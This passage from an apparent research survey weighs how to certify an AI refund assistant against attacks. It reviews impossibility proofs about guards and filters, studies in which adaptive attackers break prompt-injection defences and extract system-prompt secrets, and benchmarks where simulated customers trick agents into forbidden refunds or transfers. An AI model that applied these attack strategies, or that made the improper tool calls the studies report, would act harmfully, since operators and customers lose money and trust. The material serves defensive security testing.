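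Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real assistants, which accept only a limited amount of text. If some blocked prompt needs a long program to print it, the same argument applies. If short programs can print every blocked prompt, the statement that a prompt needs a long program is false for all of them, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker accepts no proof. This is a slip, because the theorem requires a true statement that cannot be verified, and these statements are false. Requiring a large enough set of blocked prompts would fix it.

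The announced conclusion is harder to defend if there are finitely many prompts, because a finite table could record whether to block each one, and a filter that used the table would make no mistakes. Nobody could build the table, because with a limit of a million tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of full-length prompts is a 1 followed by five million zeros. Vassilev also points out that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits within the limit. This is a good reason to distrust a claim of complete testing, but the argument doesn't depend on Gödel's work.

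Nobody seems to have published a critique of this step so far, and Vassilev doesn't seem to have replied to objections like these. The conclusion could still be true of most real assistants. Proving it would take an argument that doesn't also apply to an assistant that refuses everything, so the proof would have to assume that the assistant is useful to some degree.

### Blocking attacks without blocking customers

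Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, define a guard as a program that sees the prompt and the model's output, then blocks or passes the output. They call a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output, and exact if it also passes every permitted one. A guard that blocks everything is sound, so they ask when an exact guard can exist.

If the model can produce every finite string, an exact guard, which blocks all forbidden outputs and no others, exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some program can take any output and always finish with the right answer about whether the policy forbids it. Such a program can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether a particular string is forbidden. We can search through prompts and random choices until we find a combination that makes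 the model produce the string, then run the guard on it. The string is forbidden if and only if the guard blocks it. So if the policy is undecidable, no exact guard exists, and every sound guard, which blocks all forbidden outputs, also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

Some policies are undecidable, such as a rule that forbids every program that would perform a harmful action when run. The retailer's rules on amounts, dates and ownership are much easier to check, because a program can compare the proposed refund with the order record. Amer and colleagues point out that their impossibility result doesn't apply when outputs have a maximum length, since any policy is then decidable in principle. Deployed models have such a maximum, but that doesn't mean a good guard is easy to find or takes little compute.

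Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, define usefulness differently. They study a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model sees it, and a score for how dangerous each prompt is. They prove that no wrapper can do all of the following:

- give similar prompts similar rewrites, with no sudden jumps (continuity)
- leave safe prompts unchanged
- bring every prompt's score below the danger threshold

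The proof requires the space of prompts to be connected, meaning roughly that it is all in one piece. For example, suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, with danger increasing along it and everything below 0.5 safe. The wrapper has to leave every prompt below 0.5 unchanged, including those at 0.49 and 0.4999. If it makes no jumps, it must also leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 isn't below the threshold.

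This failure is slight, because the prompt sits exactly on the threshold. To show that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, Bhatt and colleagues need the danger to rise more steeply than the wrapper can reduce it. They report that this held in the two models they tested that had an unsafe region. They also checked the mathematics by computer, so the doubt is about whether the assumptions fit real defences. Many filters are discontinuous, refusing one message and passing another that is almost identical. They say their theorem does not cover blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, filters on outputs or changes to the model's training. They also say that a wrapper that turns every prompt into the same safe one is complete but useless. A refund assistant is allowed to refuse, so their result rules out very little for the retailer.

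### Assistants that can run programs

Other proofs rely on the fact that nobody can predict in general what a program will do. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This limit matters for assistants that write and run code.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers an assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, who reads each one and decides whether it may run. Every rule must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Suppose a program must never perform a certain operation. The gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until it happens. But no rulebook can certify all the safe programs without also certifying an unsafe one.

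Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could, for example, search for an exception and perform the forbidden operation only if it found one. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so certifying the program as safe would require proving the conjecture, which was still unresolved in November 2026.

Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that a given rulebook can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program can't certify this one, so the program searches forever and never performs the operation. With a time limit, a checker can always get the right answer by running the program for the whole period, but for some programs any checker that is always right needs roughly that long. Such cases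 were rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, so the difficulty comes mainly from programs written to cause it.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies similar reasoning to an agent whose tool can run any program. Suppose the agent runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm requires knowing whether the harmless program finishes, which no algorithm can determine for every program. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, and every known general method for solving PSPACE-complete problems can take impractically long on large cases.

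Neither of the retailer's two tools runs arbitrary programs, so ordinary code can inspect each refund call before carrying it out, without predicting anything about the conversation. The retailer would lose this advantage if it added a tool for running code, perhaps to analyse customers' spreadsheets, and let that code reach the payment system. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws a similar boundary for systems that rewrite themselves: an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for narrow systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

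Glukhov and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *LLM Censorship* that filtering a model's outputs by meaning can be undecidable, because a model can follow instructions to express the same content in another form. Amer and colleagues explain that this argument covers outputs that describe programs, and that a related one applies even to short outputs if the recipient can decode them. Glukhov and colleagues also describe attacks that combine several permitted outputs into a forbidden one. The equivalent at the refund desk is a series of refunds that each meet the $200 limit, which only a running total would catch. They conclude that developers should treat censorship as a security problem and adapt classical security controls to it, instead of relying on better models to detect bad text.

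### Steering the model and getting past the filter

Wolf and colleagues (2023) prove a theorem about the model itself that is more worrying for the retailer. In the framework of *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, any behaviour that the model has a non-zero probability of showing can be triggered by some prompt. Longer prompts can make the behaviour more likely. Training that makes wrongful refunds rare but still possible would therefore leave the assistant open to attack.

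The framework treats the model as a mixture of components, some well behaved and some badly behaved, that produce distinguishable text. A prompt is evidence about which component is producing the text. Suppose the bad component starts with odds of one in a million, and each sentence an attacker writes is twice as likely to come from it as from the rest. Each sentence doubles the odds, so they are about even after 20 sentences. After ten, they are only about one in a thousand, so limiting the length of the whole conversation could substantially reduce the risk.

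These numbers are invented, and it's unclear how well the theorem's assumptions describe real models. Vassilev criticises the assumption that a model splits into distinguishable components, and adds that Wolf and colleagues call for theory with more realistic assumptions. Still, their theorem is probably the most relevant of these results for a refund desk that relies on the model to follow the rules. A model that chooses its words by probability will usually have some small chance of making an improper tool call. The theorem doesn't cover a payment system that checks the call afterwards.

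Many operators would respond by putting a separate filter around the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) shows that this can fail because of limits on computation. Under the assumption, common in cryptography, that certain problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time, there are cases in which no efficient filter outside the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and filtering the outputs can also be intractable. Roughly, the model can make sense of disguised text that a filter with less computing power can't. An exact filter may therefore exist in theory but be too slow to use.

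This also depends on what the filter has to decide. The full problem arises when a filter has to judge a customer's intentions from the text, but not when code only checks whether an order is less than 30 days old, because that code doesn't have to interpret the message. The retailer could also block any text its filter can't interpret, but that would turn away some honest customers who write in unusual ways.

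### Continuous attack and repair

NIST's practical advice doesn't depend on the disputed step in the proof. NIST recommends that organisations keep red teams searching for new attacks, update the guardrails whenever the teams find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The stated aim is to make finding an attack require more resources than attackers have.

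The retailer has to compare that cost with what an attack earns for as long as it works. If finding an attack takes $5,000 worth of work and each use yields a $200 refund, the attacker breaks even after 25 refunds. An attack that the retailer notices and blocks after five refunds isn't worth finding. One that spreads among customers for a month could be very profitable, even if it was hard to discover.

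OpenAI reached a similar position from experience with its own products. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), the company compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, none of which it expects anyone to solve completely. It added that the nature of the problem makes deterministic security guarantees "challenging". This is an engineering judgement about indirect injection against a browser agent, so it isn't evidence for any of the theorems.

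OpenAI also described the kind of continuous testing that NIST recommends. It trained a model to attack the browser agent, rewarding successful attacks. The attacker can try an injection in a simulator, receive a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack several times before producing a final version. It found strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. OpenAI then trained the agent against the new attacks and released the updated version to all users.

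This is probably good security practice, but it makes certification harder because each retraining restarts the count of failed attacks. A retailer that follows NIST's advice would need either a certificate that covers its testing and updating process or a new test for each version.

### Which certificates remain possible

The theorems mainly concern the claim that no attack works. Wolf and colleagues give the strongest reason to doubt it when the only safeguard is the model's training, although none of the results proves that a particular refund assistant must fail. The claim can still be proved for some rules that ordinary software enforces. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can stop every forbidden action and nothing else if it sees every action, can stop each one, and has a precise list of forbidden actions. This holds even when no program could have predicted from the text what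 the assistant would do.

This also makes it possible to claim that losses are bounded, because a monitor can count refunds and dollars without judging the conversation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise favours limits outside the model. But the proof covers only the rule as written. If a customer falsely reports lamps as broken and the retailer pays $200 for each, the monitor will correctly allow every payment.

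The bounded-rate claim still holds because a guard can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them very rarely. Amer and colleagues prove this for any fixed probability distribution over outputs. However many outputs are possible, some finite set of them accounts for all but, say, a millionth of the probability. A guard that passed only the permitted outputs in that set would never pass a forbidden one, and the chance that it blocked a permitted one would be less than one in a million. Nobody has a general method for building such guards, but their existence means that undecidability alone doesn't make a high average error rate unavoidable.

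Attackers don't draw their prompts from a fixed distribution, so a low average error doesn't determine how much they can steal. Amer and colleagues use a separate lower bound on the expected loss per use, α × σ × λ. α is the share of uses by attackers, σ is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the minimum loss when that happens. With one hostile conversation in 1,000, a 1% success rate and a minimum loss of $200 per success, the bound is 0.2 cents per conversation.

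For policies that depend on meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend specifying a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and adversary, which is close to a bounded-rate claim. The theorems don't give a value for σ, so the retailer would have to measure it using attackers who can adapt to its defences.

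## Laboratory tests with attackers who adapt

A static test, which uses pre-written attacks, is the cheapest way for the retailer to measure how often attackers succeed. In experiments since 2025, adaptive attackers have repeatedly broken systems that had passed static tests. In one case, a standard pre-written attack never worked against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, but a program that could revise its attacks succeeded 75% of the time.

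### Twelve defences that had passed

That result comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested twelve published defences with attacks fitted to each one. Most of the original developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. A few months before the paper's first version, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had broken all eight defences it tested, each more than half the time.

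The twelve defences work in four ways. Some add instructions or markers to the text the model reads, some train the model on examples of attacks, and some use a separate detector. The rest rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. For example, MELON runs the model a second time on a harmless task and treats a repeated tool call as a sign of injection.

Nasr and colleagues used three main kinds of attacker. A search program proposed attacks, scored them and revised the best, with up to 800 queries per case. A learned attacker, a language model trained by trial and error, had 32 sessions of five attempts per case. The third kind was human: more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes without knowing which defences they faced. Against one defence, the team also used the target model's internal calculations. They checked apparent successes by hand because the learned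 attacker sometimes raised its score without succeeding.

The researchers ran the search program against seven of the defences on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office and travel tasks. The table compares the program with AgentDojo's standard pre-written attack, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and for GPT-5 Mini.

| Added defence | Honest tasks completed, Gemini | Fixed attack, Gemini | Search, Gemini | Fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
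|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (markers) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
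| MELON (hidden check) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack scores zero in every row for GPT-5 Mini, so a buyer who relied on it couldn't distinguish the defences from each other or from no defence. When the search program succeeded, it needed a median of only 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence.

PIGuard resisted attacks best among the detectors, but with it Gemini completed only 39% of its legitimate tasks, down from 74%, a drop that a shop couldn't accept.

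The other five defences did no better. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, succeeded a reported 2% of the time on the static test but 96% of the time when the attacker adapted. The learned attacker beat a second trained defence, StruQ, in every case, and succeeded 98% and 100% of the time against two defences aimed at jailbreaks. Against Data Sentinel, which relies on a secret key, it redirected the model to a different task with more than 80% accuracy.

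None of these tests quite matches the refund desk's problem. Ten of the defences address text hidden in material the assistant reads, and the other two address jailbreaks. Some would make little sense against a dishonest customer. For example, repeating the user's request after the untrusted text only helps if the user is honest. Nasr and colleagues also left out designs that fix the sequence of tool calls before the model reads anything untrusted, because most of their attacks would have been bound to fail against these designs.

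### What an attacker learns by failing

An adaptive attacker gets more tries than a fixed list of attacks allows, and it can learn from each one. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, separated these two advantages. They had three models attack one another in 21 simulated jobs, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets. Each attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the earlier replies and scores. The defender started each round with no memory of earlier ones, as it would if a customer closed the chat and opened a new one.

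Attackers succeeded in the first round in 3 of 945 contests. By the fifteenth round they had succeeded in 108. The success rate within 15 rounds was 7.9% against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it was still rising when the test stopped. The definition of success matters somewhat, since a broader check of the same transcripts finds 152 successes. (Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher rates, 8.3% to 19.0%, in their abstract for the ICML conference.)

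Jain and colleagues then removed some attackers' memory of their earlier attempts but still gave them 15 tries. Attackers who kept their memory succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while those without it never succeeded. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Sending the same kind of attack 15 times is therefore a poor substitute for letting an attacker react to earlier attempts.

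The average also hides large differences between jobs. Attackers got a forbidden referral code into a support reply in 30 of 45 contests, but extracted a customer-service assistant's internal information in only 3 of 45. Claude and Gemini had opposite weaknesses in a larger follow-up, so the retailer can't choose a model for refunds by its average score. Gemini accepted forged authority in 26 of 60 contests and Claude in none, while Claude leaked another user's secret in 30 of 60 and Gemini in 3.

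Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, gave their attacker much longer, and they tested direct injection. They put three secrets in a system prompt, tried nine configurations (one with no protection), and sent more than 20,000 attacks in rounds of ten. After 25 rounds, only the unprotected assistant had given up everything. The team then continued to 500 rounds or until the secrets came out:

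- Screening of the user's messages failed in round 39.
- Security rules in the system prompt failed in round 49.
- Marking off the user's text failed in round 84.
- Ranking the system prompt above the user failed in round 247.
- Security rules at both ends of the prompt failed in round 277.

The failures were abrupt. Attacks achieved almost nothing for long stretches, apart from leaking some fragments of the instructions, until a single round exposed nearly everything.

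A certifier should therefore read the upper limits calculated from failed attacks as limits on how often a search for a working attack succeeds, not on how often a known attack succeeds. The assistant with rules at both ends revealed no secrets in the first 250 attacks, which would support a 95% upper limit of 1.2%. That limit was correct, since one such success in about 2,770 attacks is a rate of 0.04%. But the attacker now has an attack that works. When Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks against the model they had originally worked on, 67% of the replays succeeded. If the refund assistant behaved similarly, its failure rate could rise from a few in ten thousand to more than half for anyone who had the attack, without any change to the assistant.

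Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, which slightly overstates their results. With all the defences except an output filter in place, the model leaked fragments of its instructions in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but never a whole secret. Their most striking result, no leaks in 15,000 attacks, came with a filter that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. The filter and the scoring program both looked for exact text, so a paraphrased or encoded secret could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. They acknowledge this gap. Several of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

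### Programs compared with people

Nasr and colleagues compared human contestants with their search program on 29 cases. At least one person succeeded in every case, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the humans, because many people made separate attempts and the program ran only once. Of the three people who tried all 29 cases, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

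*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, a program that keeps a library of what has worked and checks it before each new attack. The researchers tested it on 21 cases from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, PIMiner succeeded on its first try in 28.6% of cases and within ten tries in 42.9%. Contest entrants had succeeded in about 1.0% of their attempts against the same model.

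The gap between PIMiner and the human attackers is probably smaller than it looks. PIMiner had practised on Sonnet 4.5 with 20 other cases from the same contest, whereas the human average includes beginners and rough first drafts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) explains that comparing two success rates can mislead when the tests drew on different attacks or counted success differently. Still, a company no longer seems to need a crowd of human attackers to find attacks that a fixed list would miss.

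Against Claude Opus 4.5, PIMiner succeeded within ten tries in one case of 21, or 4.8%. It succeeded in 61.9% of cases against GPT-5.1, which it hadn't practised on either, so lack of practice doesn't seem to explain the low rate. Opus 4.5 was probably much harder for this attacker.

By late 2026, the contest's attacks had become much less effective. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note that they succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The researchers then built a swarm of attacking agents that share notes and see one another's best attempts, and tested it on 100 simulated tasks. The swarm could still get models that do well on the Arena to follow injected instructions. Every target was less resistant to more capable attackers.

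Two features of that experiment favour the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Gemini's safeguards outside the model, and the injected instruction asked for a random action that was often harmless, which a model may be less likely to detect than a theft. The effect of attacker strength is harder to dismiss, and it means that a test result can go out of date even if the retailer never changes its assistant, because next year's customers will have better models to attack it with.

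### Techniques that a test omits

An automated attacker that is rewarded for success tends to repeat whatever worked last time, so even a strong one can leave some techniques untested. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) explain in *AUTOPI* that this matters because the lowest survival rate among the techniques tested can never be below the lowest among all techniques. Leaving one out can therefore make a model look safer, but never less safe. Suppose a model survives one technique in 90% of cases and another in 40%. A test that uses only the first will give a survival rate of 90%, although an attacker who uses the second will succeed in 60% of cases.

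In Google's own testing, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of cases at 150 attempts. When the testers restricted the attacker to a single technique, the model held out in only 36%. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently didn't pursue it far enough.

Damianakis and Psounis's own program, AutoPI, tries a published catalogue of 132 variations and then refines the attempts that fail. Against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, it succeeded with more than 90% of the catalogue's broader techniques, while no rival attacker exceeded 65%. AutoPI was expected to have some advantage because it searches the same catalogue that defines the score, although Damianakis and Psounis added checks for this. Their result for Claude Haiku 5.5 is more persuasive. A fixed attack succeeded in 4.1% of cases, and AutoPI's success rate was 20% to 50% higher than those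 of the other adaptive attackers.

Repetition also weakens defences trained on the attacks a test finds. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned attackers that supply such training data. Against a small Qwen model, one succeeded on 68.75% of its practice tasks and the other on 33.39%. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each attacker's attacks. The strongest of three new attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on the more successful attacker's attacks, and 27.5% of the time against the other copy.

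He and colleagues suspect that the more successful attacker had found a few tricks and reworded them thousands of times, so the model learned to resist those and little else. The result held in three of their four comparisons, though each used only 40 test cases and most of the differences were small. Their own method rewards an attacker for finding strategies it hasn't used before. Adaptive attackers succeeded against models trained on the resulting attacks in 0% to 10% of cases.

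The retailer could easily make the same mistake by hand. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to distrust later text that contradicts the original task. In the two jobs where attackers had relied on forged authority, they succeeded in 23 of 90 contests before the change and none after it. In the job where they tried to extract another user's secret, they succeeded in 18 of 45 contests both before and after. Someone who tested only the forged-authority attacks would have thought the new paragraph had solved the problem.

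Comparisons between products can go wrong too. In *Heads of Security* (2026), two systems ranked differently under an attack adapted to their defences than under one that wasn't. A buyer who ran only the unadapted attack might have picked the wrong system.

### Why a failed attack proves less than a successful one

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a system that withstands one attacker may still fail against a better one. If the best possible attacker would succeed in 60% of cases, a weaker one may succeed in 40%, 5% or none, and testers can't infer the 60% from the weaker attacker's results. The measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve.

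PIMiner succeeded against Opus 4.5 in one of 21 cases, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 21% on its success rate in similar cases. The best attacker's rate is at least as high as PIMiner's, so this result sets no upper limit on the best attacker's rate, and testing PIMiner on a thousand more cases wouldn't set one either. Anthropic's chart for the same model shows a success rate of 33.6% within ten tries, compared with PIMiner's 4.8%. The two tests used different attacks and cases, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a certifier who had seen only PIMiner's result could have thought the model much more resistant than Anthropic's result suggests.

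Sometimes an attacker fails for reasons that have little to do with the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training models against injection, reports a test with a learned attacker. For most combinations of model and defence, the attacker's reward never rose above zero, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper therefore limits its claims to static attacks, stating that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Kurakin and colleagues found that Siren, an adaptive attacker whose code is public, rarely worked even on an earlier generation of models. A certifier who chose Siren because it was free and easy to run could therefore certify systems that a stronger attacker would break.

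Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Such a result is still some evidence that attacks succeed no more often than a stated rate, provided that the certificate specifies the attacker, its budget and the model that ran it.

### Would a customer get this far?

Developers can reasonably reply that laboratory attackers get hundreds of tries, see exactly what went wrong and never risk losing an account. *RAISED* treats adaptive attack as an extra capability that raises a separate question. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) limits every attacker's queries, because real attackers pay for each one and may expose themselves by sending repeated suspicious messages. Damianakis and Psounis concede that their set-up favours the attacker, and that their figures neither estimate the risk in real use nor set an upper limit on what other attackers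 could do.

A customer asking for a refund would have some of these advantages too, because they find out whether an attack worked when the money arrives, and the shop publishes its refund conditions. But the customer wouldn't see a detector's confidence score, which Nasr and colleagues gave their search program. Knowing how the defence works helps but isn't essential. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search program succeeded in 76% of cases without that knowledge and 95% with it.

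The stronger objection is that Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored the attacker's budget, because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how expensive it is to break. That expense matters a great deal to a retailer that pays out $200 at a time. *SecPO* (2026) tested a search attack on 80 cases, with up to 800 tries each. The attack succeeded in 90.0% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11.3% against GPT-5.5 and 8.8% against an open model that the researchers had trained to resist injection. Successful attacks cost an average of $2.68, $8.64 and $34.90 respectively, excluding the money spent on cases where the attack failed. If failed tries cost about as much as successful ones, an attacker willing to make all 800 tries on each case would spend roughly $6 per success on Gemini 3.1 Pro, $340 on GPT-5.5 and $1,300 on the trained model.

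A sensible attacker would give up sooner. Half of the successes against GPT-5.5 came within 29 tries, and quitting there lowers the cost to about $25. For the trained model, the cost is still about $270 when the attacker quits at the equivalent point. If refund fraud cost the same as these simulated attacks, a $200 refund would cover the attacker's costs against the first two models but not the third. The third would be a real improvement for the retailer even though attackers can break it. The calculation changes if an attack works twice, because the second refund costs the attacker almost nothing.

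Detection also helps. In one set of contests, Jain and colleagues let the defender remember earlier rounds, and the attackers' success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. The retailer could do something similar by linking chats to the customer's account and order. Opening a new window would then no longer wipe the record, and 800 attempts to get a refund on one lamp should be easy to notice.

But an attacker can practise privately on a copy of the retailer's assistant, since anyone can rent the same model and paste the published refund policy into a system prompt. Wang and colleagues assume that attackers can build such a copy. The attacker does need to guess the right model, because only 12% of attacks replayed against a different model in *Adaptive Adversaries* succeeded.

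A test for the refund desk could follow the same two stages. The testers would rehearse on a copy for as long as their budget allows, then get a few attempts against the real system with its account checks on. Giving them 800 tries on the live assistant would exaggerate what most customers can do there. But if they had only ten tries and no rehearsal, the test would miss the customers most likely to cause a large loss.

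## Simulated customers who try to cheat a service assistant

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker tried to get a secret or hid instructions in material that the assistant read. Three other sets of tests more closely resemble a refund desk. In these, a language model plays a customer who attacks the assistant, and the attack succeeds if the customer gets a refund, cancellation or account change that the company's policy forbids.

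### Airline passengers who know the policy

In June 2025, Nakash and colleagues at IBM adapted τ-bench, a public simulation of customer service at an airline and a shop. One model plays the customer and another plays the assistant, which has a written policy and tools that read and change a database.

τ-bench's customers don't set out to cheat, so the researchers had to find or create forbidden requests. For the airline, they ran an assistant that had no policy, compared its actions with the correct ones, and inspected the differences by hand. In 20 of the 50 tasks, the customer wanted something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. For the shop, they added a rule that the assistant must verify a secret code before touching an account, and they made the verification always fail. Any change to an order in those 30 cases therefore broke the rule. The 50 cases together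 make up τ-break.

The attacker, CRAFT, is a team of four models. One finds the policy passages that affect the request, two plan what the customer should claim and leave out, and the fourth holds the conversation. The table compares CRAFT with simpler attackers at the airline, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as both customer and assistant.

| Simulated customer | Success in one try | Success within four tries |
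|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Emotional pressure | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Text posing as new system instructions | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| Insistence | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| No strategy | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak | 35.0% | 50.0% |

A simulated customer with no strategy got the forbidden action 42.5% of the time, so much of CRAFT's success required no strategy either. Text posing as system instructions, the textbook form of direct injection, raised that rate by only five percentage points. The famous jailbreak succeeded less often than simply asking, although with 20 cases the difference could be chance. A certifier who tested only with famous jailbreaks could therefore have rated this assistant safer than a certifier who simply asked for forbidden actions would have.

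Knowing the policy helped the attacker. CRAFT's success rate fell from 70% to 55% without the model that reads the policy. This supports giving testers the retailer's refund conditions.

With GPT-4o as the attacker, CRAFT's success rate at the airline ranged from 54% against DeepSeek-V3 to 80% against Qwen2.5. At the shop, it ranged from 2.5% against GPT-4o to 32% against Qwen2.5. The shop cases all test one simple rule, so they don't show that shops are safer than airlines, though *Language Model Agents Under Attack* did find airline support the easiest to exploit. All five models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

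Nakash and colleagues also tested three defences that changed the assistant's prompt. Averaged over the five models, CRAFT succeeded 67.5% of the time with no defence. Telling the assistant that the policy outranks the customer lowered this to 64%, repeating the whole policy before each reply lowered it to 57%, and repeating only the relevant passages lowered it to 51%. Given four tries, CRAFT succeeded in 76% of cases against the last defence and 85% with no defence. They didn't simulate any honest customers, so part of the improvement may have come from assistants refusing more requests of every kind.

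### Callers to a bank

*FraudBench*, from August 2026, uses newer models and a simulated bank. The assistant has 17 tools and a library of 698 internal policy documents. *FraudBench* includes 150 handwritten attacks and reports results for 107 of them. Ninety of these cover ten kinds of fraud, with nine attacks each. The other 17 are longer, and in them something said or done earlier makes a later, ordinary-looking request improper. For example, a customer is allowed to move money between their own accounts, but not after admitting that the money belongs to someone else.

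Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted 64.5% of the attacks, Nemotron-3 Ultra 57.9%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 53.3% and gpt-oss-120b 49.5%. Each model faced each attack only once, so the gaps between neighbouring models could easily be due to chance.

The differences between kinds of fraud are larger. Across all four models, the assistants resisted 27 of 36 attacks that used instruction-like text, which *FraudBench* classes as prompt injection. They resisted only 16 of 36 false claims by account holders, such as disputes that the account's records contradict, and 5 of 36 attempts to launder money. A false dispute is the bank's equivalent of a wrongful refund. If other assistants show the same pattern, a certificate limited to injected instructions would cover a part of the problem that they already handle fairly well.

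The scores are hard to translate into losses. In many cases, an assistant must not only refuse but also recognise the warning sign, or give the right reason when it hands the caller to a human, so some failures cost the bank nothing. The grader was a language model that judged the conversation without separately checking the accounts, so it could also pass an assistant that sounded careful while making a forbidden transfer.

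The test also gave the assistants the relevant policy documents, which they might not be given in practice. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to search the library itself, its resistance fell from 64.5% to 51.0%. If the retailer's assistant looks up its own rules, the testers should make it do so during the test. *FraudBench* describes plans to add matched honest callers but has no results for them yet.

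### A shop with cheats and honest customers

Hashemi Rad and colleagues included honest customers as well as attackers in the simulated shop of TACT-Bench (November 2026). They wrote 17 attack stories and 23 matching honest requests. Each attack story was about a different rule, such as the deadline for returns, the destination of a refund or the procedure for resetting a password. They made nine versions of each story and request, with different names and orders, for a total of 153 attacks and 207 honest requests.

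Their main failure rate includes cases where the assistant resisted the attack but then didn't complete a permitted request. The table separates out cases where it called a forbidden tool or made an unauthorised change.

| Assistant | Main failure rate | Forbidden or unauthorised action | Honest requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 48.4% | 24.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.1% | 23.5% | 87.0% |
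| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.5% | 23.5% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.9% | 12.4% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.6% | 13.4% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.2% | 6.0% | 94.5% |

The main failure rate understates the differences between the assistants because it includes attacks in which the assistant took no improper action but failed to provide permitted help. These cases made up between 19% and 24% of attacks for every model. Without them, Mistral Large 3 failed about four times as often as Claude Opus 4.8. A certificate about refunds should use the rate of improper actions.

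A single average also doesn't show which rules an assistant keeps. When customers tried to return goods after the deadline, the three models at the top of the table failed in 89% to 100% of attempts, while the other three never failed. But when a customer wanted a refund without sending the item back, those other three failed every time by the main measure. A retailer with a 30-day return limit would care a lot about the first result, but might not offer refunds without returns.

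The nine versions of a story are too similar to count as separate evidence, so Hashemi Rad and colleagues resampled whole stories. This gave a 95% interval of 24% to 55% around the average main failure rate of 39%.

In a second set of tests, the customer first completed an unrelated honest request and then attacked in the same conversation. The main failure rate rose for all six models, from an average of 39% to 56%. Longer conversations alone didn't explain the increase. Sending the policy again before the attack didn't help the two models on which the researchers tried it, although similar reminders had helped most of the older models in the IBM tests. Testers who open every conversation with the attack will probably underestimate how often an assistant fails when the customer makes an honest request first.

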